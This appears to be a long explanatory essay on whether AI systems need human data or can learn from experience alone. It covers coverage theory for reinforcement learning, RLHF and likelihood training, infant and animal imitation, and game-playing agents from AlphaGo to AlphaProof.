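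Sutton told Patel that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth. The prior in Korbak and colleagues' formula is about behaviour. A probability of 0.01 for "54" means that the base policy writes "54" on average once in a hundred attempts, and that probability need not reflect any belief about apples. In their derivation, the learner updates on the assumption that its answer is optimal. This evidence is unusual because the developer sets its strength by choosing β, whereas nobody can choose how strongly a footprint suggests a burglar.

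The formula shows that a policy learned from text can function as a prior once somebody supplies a reward, which answers the claim that it can't. But the random learner's policy would also count as a prior, even though it gives the right answer a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁷. To call the base model's probabilities prior knowledge, one has to show that they favour answers that will earn reward. The formula doesn't show this, because it takes π₀ as given.

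The prior also gives only a probability for each answer. Sutton wants an agent to predict what its actions will cause, which the model would have to learn separately.

### How good does the starting policy have to be?

Coverage theory turns this into a question about numbers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how many answers a learner must sample, and how many rewards it must collect, to get close to the optimum π* for the penalised objective. They measure the starting policy by its coverage coefficient,

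C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

over all prompts x and answers y. In the example with a prior of 0.01, C is 0.60/0.01, or 60. With a prior of 10⁻⁶ it is about 148, which looks surprisingly good for such a poor start. The reason is that π* itself gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.00015, so matching it is a modest target. The penalty prevents C from ever exceeding exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

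Foster and colleagues' main negative result applies to any algorithm that can learn about answers only by sampling them from the base policy or from adjusted versions of it. Each answer has d numerical features, and training adjusts one weight per feature:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(θ · φ(x, y) / β)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. This resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer. They assume that some setting of the weights gives the optimal policy, that the list of weights has length at most 1, and that rewards differ by at most 1. Suppose an algorithm succeeds on every such problem with at most Y possible answers and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. Then either it asks for at least Y/8 rewards, which is hopeless when Y counts every possible text, or the number of answers it samples is at least of the order of

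min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C* }

When β is small and there are many features, the first two terms are very large and C* determines the limit. In the proof, only one answer is good, and the learner doesn't know which. It can guess settings of the weights, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with d, or it can draw about C* answers until the good one appears.

The theorem limits computation, not the number of rewards. An earlier exploration method, XPO, needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to get within ε of the optimum, however poor the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently in general. Foster and colleagues then give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that is efficient in both computation and rewards. It draws many pairs of answers from the base policy, collects rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored, and fits a reward model to the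 results. It then uses that model to filter further answers from the base policy. Ignoring logarithms and fixed quantities such as β, the number of rewards grows as d²/ε for small ε, and the number of samples grows as C times the square of the number of rewards.

This matters because Sutton's preferred rewards are often slow. A developer who has to wait months to learn whether a treatment worked can't collect many rewards, but can sample thousands of proposed treatments in the meantime. With good coverage, the developer can use more samples in place of some rewards.

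These results describe the hardest problems that meet the assumptions. In the proof, wrong answers give almost no hint about the right one, whereas a half-finished program may pass some of its tests. The algorithms also rely on the simple last-layer model, and extending them to full networks is still an open problem.

Working through an answer in pieces can reduce the requirement further. Suppose the optimal policy is at most twice as likely as the base policy to choose the right token at each of H steps. The coverage coefficient for whole answers can then be as large as 2ᴴ, or about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that returns to a partial answer and tries different continuations can depend on the factor of 2 instead of 2ᴴ, provided that the optimal policy can be built one token at a time from the same kind of features. This method suits text and proofs,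 where a program can restore any earlier state, much better than medicine, where a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different drug.

Any policy with good coverage would do, including one that an earlier agent learned from experience, so human text isn't required. Still, Foster and colleagues describe a pretrained model as encoding "substantial prior knowledge", such as whether a program is syntactically valid, and call its coverage a form of hidden knowledge, so they evidently don't share Sutton's definition.

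### Does next-token prediction provide coverage?

A model could predict text well on average and still give almost no probability to the answers that matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when this happens. Write π_D for the process that produced the training text and π̂ for the trained model. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability, for an answer y drawn from π_D, that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

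It is the share of answers in the data to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low. Smaller values are better.

Chen and colleagues connect this to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The method falls short of a good policy for the task by roughly that policy's coverage profile at N, and a good profile is necessary and sufficient for the method to work. If 10% of the data's answers to a question are correct, and the model gives a share ε of the data's answers a probability at least N/10 times too low, the resulting error is at most about 10ε. The link to reinforcement learning is less firm. The paper cites evidence that best-of-N results predict how well a model does after reinforcement learning, but it says only that some form of coverage is thought necessary for methods such as GRPO.

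An obvious way to guarantee coverage is through the training loss. For any N above e, about 2.7, Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂) / ln(N/e)

But the divergence on the right adds up over a whole answer. A divergence of only 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Reducing the error to 0.1 this way would then take around e¹⁰⁰ samples.

Their main theorem shows that the true position can be much better. Let n be the number of training examples, and let M(ε) be the number of models one would need so that every model in the class is within ε of one of them in log-probability, on every answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that maximises the likelihood of the data satisfies, up to a constant factor,

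Cov_N ≲ (1 / ln N) × min over ε of [ln M(ε)/n + ε] + [ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n

for N of at least 8 and a fixed constant c. More data lowers both terms. The first also falls as N rises, and the second measures the class of models only at a very coarse resolution. The length of the answer doesn't appear explicitly, though it can enter through M.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true process exactly and that training finds the best model in the class. Real pretraining probably meets neither condition. Chen and colleagues find that when a model is trained by small gradient steps in a single pass over the data, coverage can again get worse with length, although rescaling the gradients removes the problem in their simplified model. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage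 predicted success within N attempts better than the divergence did.

The data must also contain good answers already, with a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero, and this assumption matters more for Sutton's argument. Chen and colleagues use an example to show how likelihood training treats rare answers. Suppose one answer appears on one page in 10,000, and a model trains on 1,000 pages. The chance that none of those pages contains the answer is about 90%, in which case the model gives it a probability of exactly 0. The model's divergence from the data is then infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.0001, because the missing answer is such a small share of the text.

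This error is negligible for imitating the data, but it may make discovery impossible, because the rare answer could be the only one that solves a hard problem, and the Bayesian formula leaves a probability of 0 at 0. Networks that use ordinary next-token probabilities never reach exactly 0, but a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ is no more useful. This is a precise version of Silver and Sutton's complaint that human data can't contain theorems nobody has proved. But a new proof may consist of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, in which case the model could have good coverage of each step despite very poor coverage of the whole proof.

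A model can start with good coverage and lose it during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the base model's coverage coefficient is at most 6, but coverage gets worse as the reward increases. The paper also describes a result in which a staged curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the problem size. So the starting policy and the order of the tasks can partly substitute for each other.

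### What does a reward add to imitation?

If likelihood training can supply so much, why do developers also use reinforcement learning? The question is most pressing for RLHF, because no step after collecting the human comparisons adds information about what people prefer.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. This requires that the reward models can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the policies, and that both stages find their exact optimum. A version of this procedure with a penalty for leaving the base policy gives the same result as DPO, provided that the best policies lie within the policy class.

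Their experiments gave a different result. They trained language models from the Pythia family to summarise online posts, using the same human comparisons and the same optimiser for both methods. The direct method learned from the recorded summaries. In the second method, the policy wrote 25 new summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method did clearly better, and its lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the number of comparisons.

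Nearly tripling the set of prompts barely improved the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The explanation that the tests did not rule out is that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, one can check a route by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simpler rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by a simple rule.

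Swamy and colleagues predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging were no simpler than producing. When they asked for two-word summaries, the gain fell to at most about one percentage point. In another test, they scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference text, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could copy it out. The second method gave no improvement in that test. Both results fit the hypothesis, though all of these tests used short summaries and fairly small models.

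The finding complicates Sutton's contrast between imitation and reward. In these experiments, reinforcement learning helped even though the reward contained no ground truth beyond the human comparisons, so an improvement after reinforcement learning does not prove that the earlier training lacked ground truth. Automatic checks are different because each test of a new attempt produces information that the training text may not have contained.

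### Fossil fuels

Patel defends human data with a comparison he takes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a talk at a machine-learning conference in December 2024, as The Decoder reported, Sutskever said that "we have but one internet" and likened training data to fossil fuels because both are finite. Sutskever used the comparison as a warning, but Patel argues that a fuel that runs out can still be a necessary stage, since nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants. Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution serves a similar purpose.

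Patel claims that nobody could yet have trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The cold-start arithmetic supports this claim for models that write long answers and are graded at the end. He concedes that a later method will probably need no initial knowledge and outperform those that do, so he and Sutton disagree less about what will eventually work best than about the first steps towards it.

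The comparison also supports Sutton in one respect. Countries that built their power stations, pipelines and cars around fossil fuels have found it expensive to change, and Sutton complains that researchers have historically become committed to human knowledge in much the same way. He expects engineers eventually to start new robots from copies of experienced ones, which would provide the coverage that the theory requires as well as human text does. The first robot would still need another way to overcome the cold start, such as a series of tasks beginning with some that a random policy can solve.

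## Do animals and children start from imitation?

Animals start learning without any text to copy, and Sutton takes this as evidence that machines could do the same. When Patel told him that children first learn by imitating people, he replied, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes around without anyone giving them examples of how to do it. He also said that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but not for imitation. Patel brought up school, and Sutton answered that formal schooling is a late exception that nobody should base a theory on, and that squirrels learn all about the world without it.

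On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton said that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed added that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a very different sound. The pupil hears a word and has to find movements that produce something like it.

Karpathy agrees with this argument, which is against supervised learning, where each training example comes with the correct output. Animals watch demonstrations, he writes, but no other animal moves their limbs for them. The nearest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to show the child how to use a spoon, which is rare and may still work more like observation. He compares a human pupil to a model that reads a worked example, attempts a new problem, and earns a reward of 1 for getting it right.

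Imitation is broader than supervised learning, though. A child who sees someone twist the lid off a jar and then tries twisting has copied something useful without being given any muscle commands. The argument about muscles doesn't rule out this kind of copying. It also doesn't apply to language models, because their inputs and outputs are the same kind of tokens, so a page of text supplies the exact output to copy. This is one reason Sutton is right that pretraining is unlike anything in nature.

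### Do newborns copy faces?

When Patel insisted that children imitate, Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?" Psychologists have argued about that period for almost fifty years. To copy a face, an infant has to match what it sees to movements of its own face, which it can't see. Researchers call this the correspondence problem (*Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*). The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants begin to copy faces at around 8 to 12 months. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that infants 12 to 21 days old already copied facial and hand gestures. This suggested that people can imitate from birth, though their first study had only six infants.

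Later results were mixed. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes a review by Ray and Heyes of 37 experiments on 17 gestures, in which only sticking out the tongue gave reliably positive results. Even that may not be imitation, because infants may stick out their tongues at anything interesting. Susan Jones found in 2006 that four-week-olds stuck out their tongues more while music was playing.

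*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) therefore used many more comparisons. The researchers showed 106 infants 11 displays for a minute each, at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine displays were gestures made by a person, such as sticking out her tongue, smiling or saying "mmm", and two were objects, such as a spoon poking through a tube. The researchers counted how often the infants made each of the nine gestures during every display. An infant who copies should stick out its tongue more often when it sees a person do so than during any of the other ten displays.

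None of the nine gestures passed this test among the 64 infants followed across all four ages. Infants stuck out their tongues more when shown a protruding tongue than when shown a spoon or a hand, but no more than when shown an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Many earlier experiments had used only one control. When Oostenbroek and colleagues used only the open mouth, they too found apparent imitation at 1 week and at 9 weeks. They found none when the control was a happy face. In 14 of the 36 combinations of gesture and age, infants made the gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing at least one of the ten controls. In no combination did they make it more often than after every control.

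Thirteen researchers in the field, including Meltzoff, blamed the study's design. A reanalysis of the same data found significant copying of tongue protrusion at all four ages. Members of the original team replied in *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) that this analysis was statistically liberal and post hoc. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019), Nagy, Pilling and colleagues analysed video of 42 newborns frame by frame and concluded that the babies copied tongue, head and finger movements within three days of birth.

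Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (2021), combined 336 results from 26 papers. Infants made a gesture more often after seeing it, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. But most of the results cluster around zero, and very large ones from a few laboratories pull up the average. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation. Which research group ran the study did explain it, and six of the 16 groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also reported bigger effects, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the groups that found imitation may be doing something right that nobody has recorded. Several members of Davis's team had worked on the 2016 study, so they weren't neutral, though including its results didn't significantly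 change the average.

The case for imitation at birth is weak, and Sutton is probably right about the first months. Children also learn a great deal by trial and error soon afterwards. Karen Adolph and colleagues reported in 2012 that toddlers learning to walk averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. But Oostenbroek and colleagues think copying may begin at around six to eight months, years before school.

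### Seals, manioc and puzzle boxes

Patel's better evidence concerns older children and adults. He described the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist he had also interviewed, on how people pass on skills that no individual could work out alone. To eat seal in the Arctic, for example, a person has to know how to make the bait, find the animal and prepare the meat without being poisoned. The young learn this by copying their elders, perhaps with small adjustments.

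Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives an example more directly relevant to reinforcement learning. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who experimented would conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. Trial and error fails here because the remaining cyanide would take years to cause harm, far too long for anyone to connect the harm with a skipped step.

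Children seem well suited to learning such recipes. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds, and young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary, how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, then used it in a second hole to reach the reward. The chimpanzees copied both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the first when the box was transparent and they could see that the stick only hit a barrier. The children copied both steps with either box. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and Derek Lyons and colleagues found in 2007 that it persisted even after they warned children not to copy unnecessary steps.

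A learner that drops every step with no visible purpose does better on the puzzle box but worse at preparing manioc. The experiment also counts against Sutton's claim that imitation plays no part in how animals learn, since the chimpanzees copied when they couldn't see how the box worked. Davis and colleagues note that apes usually try to reproduce the result they saw rather than the exact sequence of actions, so Sutton could fairly say that faithful copying is mostly a human habit.

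When Patel put Henrich's account to him, Sutton agreed with it but called culture "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". People were animals before they had language, and he thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel had already argued that we should try to explain what makes humans special, since no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors.

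They were partly answering different questions. People have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, who had no semiconductors. This suggests that culture may well be a small addition to the machinery of learning, but that it makes an enormous difference to what that machinery can achieve. Sutton seems to have moved towards saying so. On the 2026 podcast he called learning from others "extremely important", and Javed said that their agents should encounter human culture as part of their experience and learn from it.

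The layer of imitation, whatever its size, is a problem for Sutton's argument about priors. A child who has watched someone use the puzzle box still has to work out how to grip the stick, but is much more likely to try the second hole than a child who hasn't, and the reward then confirms the choice. Someone else's behaviour has given the child a policy that makes a good action likely enough to find, and defenders of pretraining claim that text does the same for a model.

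### How a finch learns its song

Songbirds combine copying with trial and error in a different way. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult, usually his father, and memorises the song. His first attempts are quiet and variable, and over several weeks of practice they come to resemble the song he memorised. In white-crowned sparrows, memorising can end months before practice begins. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported that sparrows he had deafened during that interval never developed a normal song, although they had heard one at the right age. Memorising a song doesn't teach the bird how to produce it, so he has to hear his own attempts and compare them with the memory.

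Write m for the commands that the bird sends to its vocal muscles, s(m) for the sound they produce, and s* for the memorised song. Behaviour cloning, the kind of imitation used in pretraining, would raise the probability of the tutor's own commands m*. The young bird never observes m*, and in a different body it might not produce the same song anyway. What he can do is try different commands and favour those with a high value of

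r(m) = −(distance between s(m) and s*)

This is reinforcement learning with a reward that comes from an example. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues found a signal that fits this description in the brains of zebra finches. While adult males sang, a computer played a brief distorting sound over one chosen syllable on some renditions but not others. The researchers recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, into a part of the brain that birds use to learn song. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when a distortion might have come but didn't.

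A temporal-difference learner would compute much the same thing. Suppose a clean syllable is worth 1, a distorted one is worth 0, and half the renditions are distorted. The expected value is 0.5, so a clean syllable gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one gives −0.5. The outcome that counted was how the song sounded, since the birds received no food reward. These adults already knew their songs, so the experiment doesn't show how they learned them. But Erin Hisey and colleagues reported in 2018 that young finches need the same dopamine circuit to copy a tutor.

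Birdsong is the closest natural case of imitation setting the goal for reinforcement learning, and it contradicts Sutton's claim that imitation has no ground truth. A male finch learns from another bird what his song should sound like. He can check himself against that standard whenever he sings, which meets Sutton's demand for a check that is available in normal life. The quality of the standard depends on the tutor, so a finch that grows up hearing a strange song tends to learn a strange song, much as a model can learn a wrong answer from a misprinted worksheet.

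The finch is weaker evidence for pretraining before reinforcement learning than it may seem. The tutor supplies the finch's reward, but the finch still begins by babbling, whereas pretraining supplies a model's starting policy. The nearest equivalents in machine learning are reward models trained on human examples and methods that reward a model when its reasoning leads it to the next token of a document. Swamy and colleagues' tests supported the explanation that judging an output can be easier to learn than producing one, and the finch also fits that explanation.

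### What does evolution supply?

Babbling doesn't start completely at random, and Karpathy thinks hardly any animal behaviour does. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained policy would. Karpathy concludes that evolution gives animals a powerful starting point, that much of what looks like learning is the brain maturing, and that the rest is closer to fine-tuning. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet, and he calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution".

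In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge more than it gives them knowledge. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome has one bit for every 16,000 of them. Pretraining, by contrast, sets each of a model's weights directly, and a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes a weight.

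Karpathy accepted much of this. He answered that pretraining gives a model facts and, separately, develops general methods, such as learning from examples in its context. Only the general methods resemble what evolution does on Patel's account. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back, because the models rely on memory and struggle with anything unlike the internet. He would like researchers to find a way to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". This partly concedes Sutton's point, since it treats much of what models absorb from text as a hindrance.

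The size of the genome doesn't rule out inherited knowledge, however, and evolution supplies some content as well as ways to learn. Running is a specific skill, and the zebra has most of it before it has time to practise. Finches also inherit preferences about song. Males that grow up without a tutor sing abnormally. Olga Fehér and colleagues found in 2009 that when young birds learned from such males, and later birds learned from them, the song became close to normal within three or four generations, even though no bird in the line had heard a normal song.

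Sutton has a better reply to the zebra example, which is that evolution didn't copy experts. Foals that ran badly left fewer descendants, so success in the world shaped what later generations inherited. The zebra shows that animals start with a prior, and that a prior can even supply most of a skill. But that prior came from selection by consequences, which is much more like Sutton's trial and error than like predicting the next word of a web page.

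### From animals to machines

Neither Sutton nor Karpathy thinks machines have to follow biology. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that animals are an inspiration but not a constraint. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that different pressures shape animals and language models. An animal that fails badly at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution favours general competence. A language model doesn't die when it miscounts the letters in a word, and its developers select it mainly for imitating text, solving the problems in its training set and pleasing users. He says language models may one day become more like animals, or may end up related to them as planes are to birds.

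Examples from nature can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Children copy a procedure, benefit from it and improve it later, so a learner can sometimes get a usable prior by copying. Squirrels understand the physical world without text, so not every learner needs text to do so. But they don't show that a machine could do the same, because a squirrel inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas an untrained network starts with random weights.

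Animals and children provide less evidence about Sutton's other argument, that human knowledge helps at first and then holds a system back. Over-imitation looks a little like that, since the children kept poking at a barrier that the chimpanzees had learned to ignore. But people also drop useless steps over time, and humans, who copy faithfully, have ended up with far more technology than chimpanzees, who don't. Whether early copying limits what a machine can discover later depends on how its training works. Researchers can test for this limit directly by training the same system with and without human examples.

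## What happened when agents were trained with and without human data?

The closest thing to a controlled experiment comes from games, where researchers can train a program with and without human data and have the two versions play each other. Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2022, which is old for this field, but they still matter because nobody has trained a general-purpose system as capable as a language model without human text.

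### Go

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it first learned to imitate human experts from 30 million positions in their games, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started with random weights and the rules of Go.

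For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability p(a) to every legal move a, and a number v that predicts the result of the game. The program then runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network as a guide. This search produces its own move probabilities, π(a), which are usually better than p(a) because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, training reduces

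loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

The second part is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, with the search's moves as targets instead of a person's. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitating a stronger version of itself, while the results of real games keep correcting the predictions that guide the search.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games that people had played on an online Go server. The loss had the same form, but the target was now the human move, and the game's result counted for much less. This network chose the same move as the human player 60.4% of the time, better than any earlier program. It started out stronger than the self-taught network but fell behind within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on how such programs work, puts the final gap at about 500 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, a player who is d points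 ahead can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is about 95% for a gap of 500. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves even as it lost to a network that predicted them less well.

That experiment compares imitation alone with self-play alone, whereas defenders of pretraining want imitation followed by self-play. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, learned from human games first and then from self-play, using the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat it 89–11.

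The match suggests that starting from human games made the final program weaker, but Master also used features and simulated play designed by hand, so the human games may not be the cause. AlphaGo Zero's better-known 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol is even harder to interpret, because two improvements to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. Master's own record shows that if human games did limit it, the limit was well above the level of the best human players.

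AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including standard corner sequences, some of which it later dropped for its own variations. Self-play therefore confirmed that many human moves were good. This counts against Sutton's claim about prior knowledge, because a program that had copied those moves would have started with some correct knowledge of the game.

DeepMind soon extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which surpassed the leading chess program without training on any human games. MuZero later searched with a model it had learned instead of the rules, but it still trained on a vast number of games in which a computer applied those rules perfectly.

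### StarCraft

The video game StarCraft II gave nearly the opposite result. Two players build bases and armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. A player has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and may take thousands of actions in a game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

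AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. That alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To find out what the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues added it one use at a time:

| How the agent used human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
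| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games to follow | 1,540 |

A program that never acts is rated 0 on this scale, and the easiest opponent built into the game is rated 418. The agent trained without human data has an expected score of only about 17% against that opponent.

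The human starting point accounts for much of the difference between 149 and 1,020. But reinforcement learning from that start added only 84 points to imitation alone, and penalizing departures from human play added another 380. A good part of the benefit of human data therefore came during reinforcement learning as well as before it.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why a good start may not be enough. If an agent has learned to fight well with ground units, building aircraft will make it lose more often until it also learns to fly them well, which takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps. An agent that follows its reward will abandon aircraft before then. The penalty keeps such strategies in use long enough for the agent to improve them. *SCC* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft agent, also treats the variety of human strategies as a more important benefit than the strong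 start.

These tests used one map and one match-up and stopped after 10 billion steps, so the score of 149 doesn't show the most that learning from scratch could achieve. The human data may have discouraged AlphaStar from finding strategies that people don't use, but Vinyals and colleagues call that data "critical" to good performance.

Agents don't necessarily need human demonstrations to learn other complex video games. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a team game, by playing against itself, and beat a professional team in 2019. Its developers used human knowledge to design the reward, which gave credit for useful steps as well as for winning. They also restricted the choice of characters and programmed some behaviour by hand.

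### Minecraft

In Minecraft, players collect materials and use them to make better tools, which let them reach rarer materials such as diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used online videos to train an OpenAI agent to play the game. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. A network learned from 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the action at each moment of a video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can use later frames. The researchers used this network to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network to imitate the players.

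The imitator played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the human contractors made 5.44. But after reinforcement learning it could make diamond tools, which take a proficient person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues found that an agent that started reinforcement learning from scratch barely learned to collect wood.

This is because the controls require an agent facing a tree to choose "attack" 60 times in a row to get one log. If it attacks at random half the time, it needs an average of 2⁶¹ − 2 actions to produce a run of 60. At 20 actions a second, this would take about 3.7 billion years.

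Yet less than a year later, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported that their agent, DreamerV3, had collected diamonds without any human data. A version appeared in Nature in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 found diamonds reliably, while the other algorithms in the comparison got no further than an iron pickaxe. It is much closer to Sutton's ideal than a language model is, because it learns a transition model from its own play and improves its policy by practising on the futures the model predicts.

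DreamerV3, however, played a much easier research version of the game, in which making an item takes one action instead of a series of mouse movements and blocks break much faster. If a log took five attacks in a row instead of 60, a random player would get one in about 62 actions, or three seconds. The agent also received a reward for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, which were chosen by people who knew the game. The two studies show that imitation can overcome a cold start in Minecraft, and that simpler controls, intermediate rewards and a better algorithm can do so without imitation. They don't show whether DreamerV3 could have learned from scratch with VPT's mouse and keyboard controls.

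*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the next agent in the series, Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds after training only on recordings of human play, without practising in the game itself. It learned from the recordings how the game responds to a player's actions, then did reinforcement learning within its own predictions of the game. It did substantially better than the VPT agent trained on recordings alone, and used a hundredth of the data.

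Human recordings can therefore supply a transition model, which Sutton says imitation leaves out. But Dreamer 4 had recordings that paired actions with their results on screen, which most text doesn't provide. The study also found that a network trained to predict Minecraft was a better starting point for copying human players than Gemma 3, a general model from Google trained largely on text and images. This supports Sutton's view that predicting consequences is better preparation than predicting text, at least for an agent acting in Minecraft.

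### Diplomacy

A player in Go or StarCraft has one opponent, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Diplomacy has seven players, who each control a European power and need one another's help to advance. In no-press Diplomacy, they can't talk, so they have to infer from each other's moves who is willing to cooperate.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy from scratch. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game it played well among copies of itself, but its strategy was incompatible with those of agents first trained on human games. When one DORA played against six of those agents, it scored less than an equal share of the points.

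Game theory explains the difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees at least an even result on average against any opponent, if the players alternate sides. Self-play can approach that strategy without human data. With several players, more than one convention can be stable, just as driving on the left or the right is safe if everyone does the same. An agent trained only by self-play may settle on a convention that works well with its copies but badly with people.

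In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues used a different method to train a new agent, Diplodocus. It first learned to imitate human players, then trained against itself with a penalty for departing too far from the imitator's policy. With this penalty, the best policy at each decision has the same form as Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian formula, with the imitator as the prior and the expected score as the reward.

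In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games.

The agents of 2021 and 2022 also differed in their search and training methods, so the tournament doesn't isolate the value of human data. DORA's trouble among agents trained on human data is better evidence of that value, because the same algorithm had already reached superhuman strength in the two-player version.

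Diplomacy is also a counterexample to Sutton's contrast between predicting what a person would do and predicting what will happen. When the next event is another person's move, these are the same prediction. A player who can predict people well has a good part of a transition model and can check its predictions against the next turn.

### Formal mathematics

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's leading example of learning from experience, relied on human material at several points. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the system in full in Nature in November 2025. Its network first learned to predict a large body of code and mathematical text, then to imitate steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning followed, with Lean checking every proof.

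AlphaProof also needed problems to solve. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but theorem proving has no comparable source of worthwhile problems. Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems written in ordinary language and used a model to translate them into roughly 80 million formal statements. Some translations changed the meaning of the problem, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving the resulting statement.

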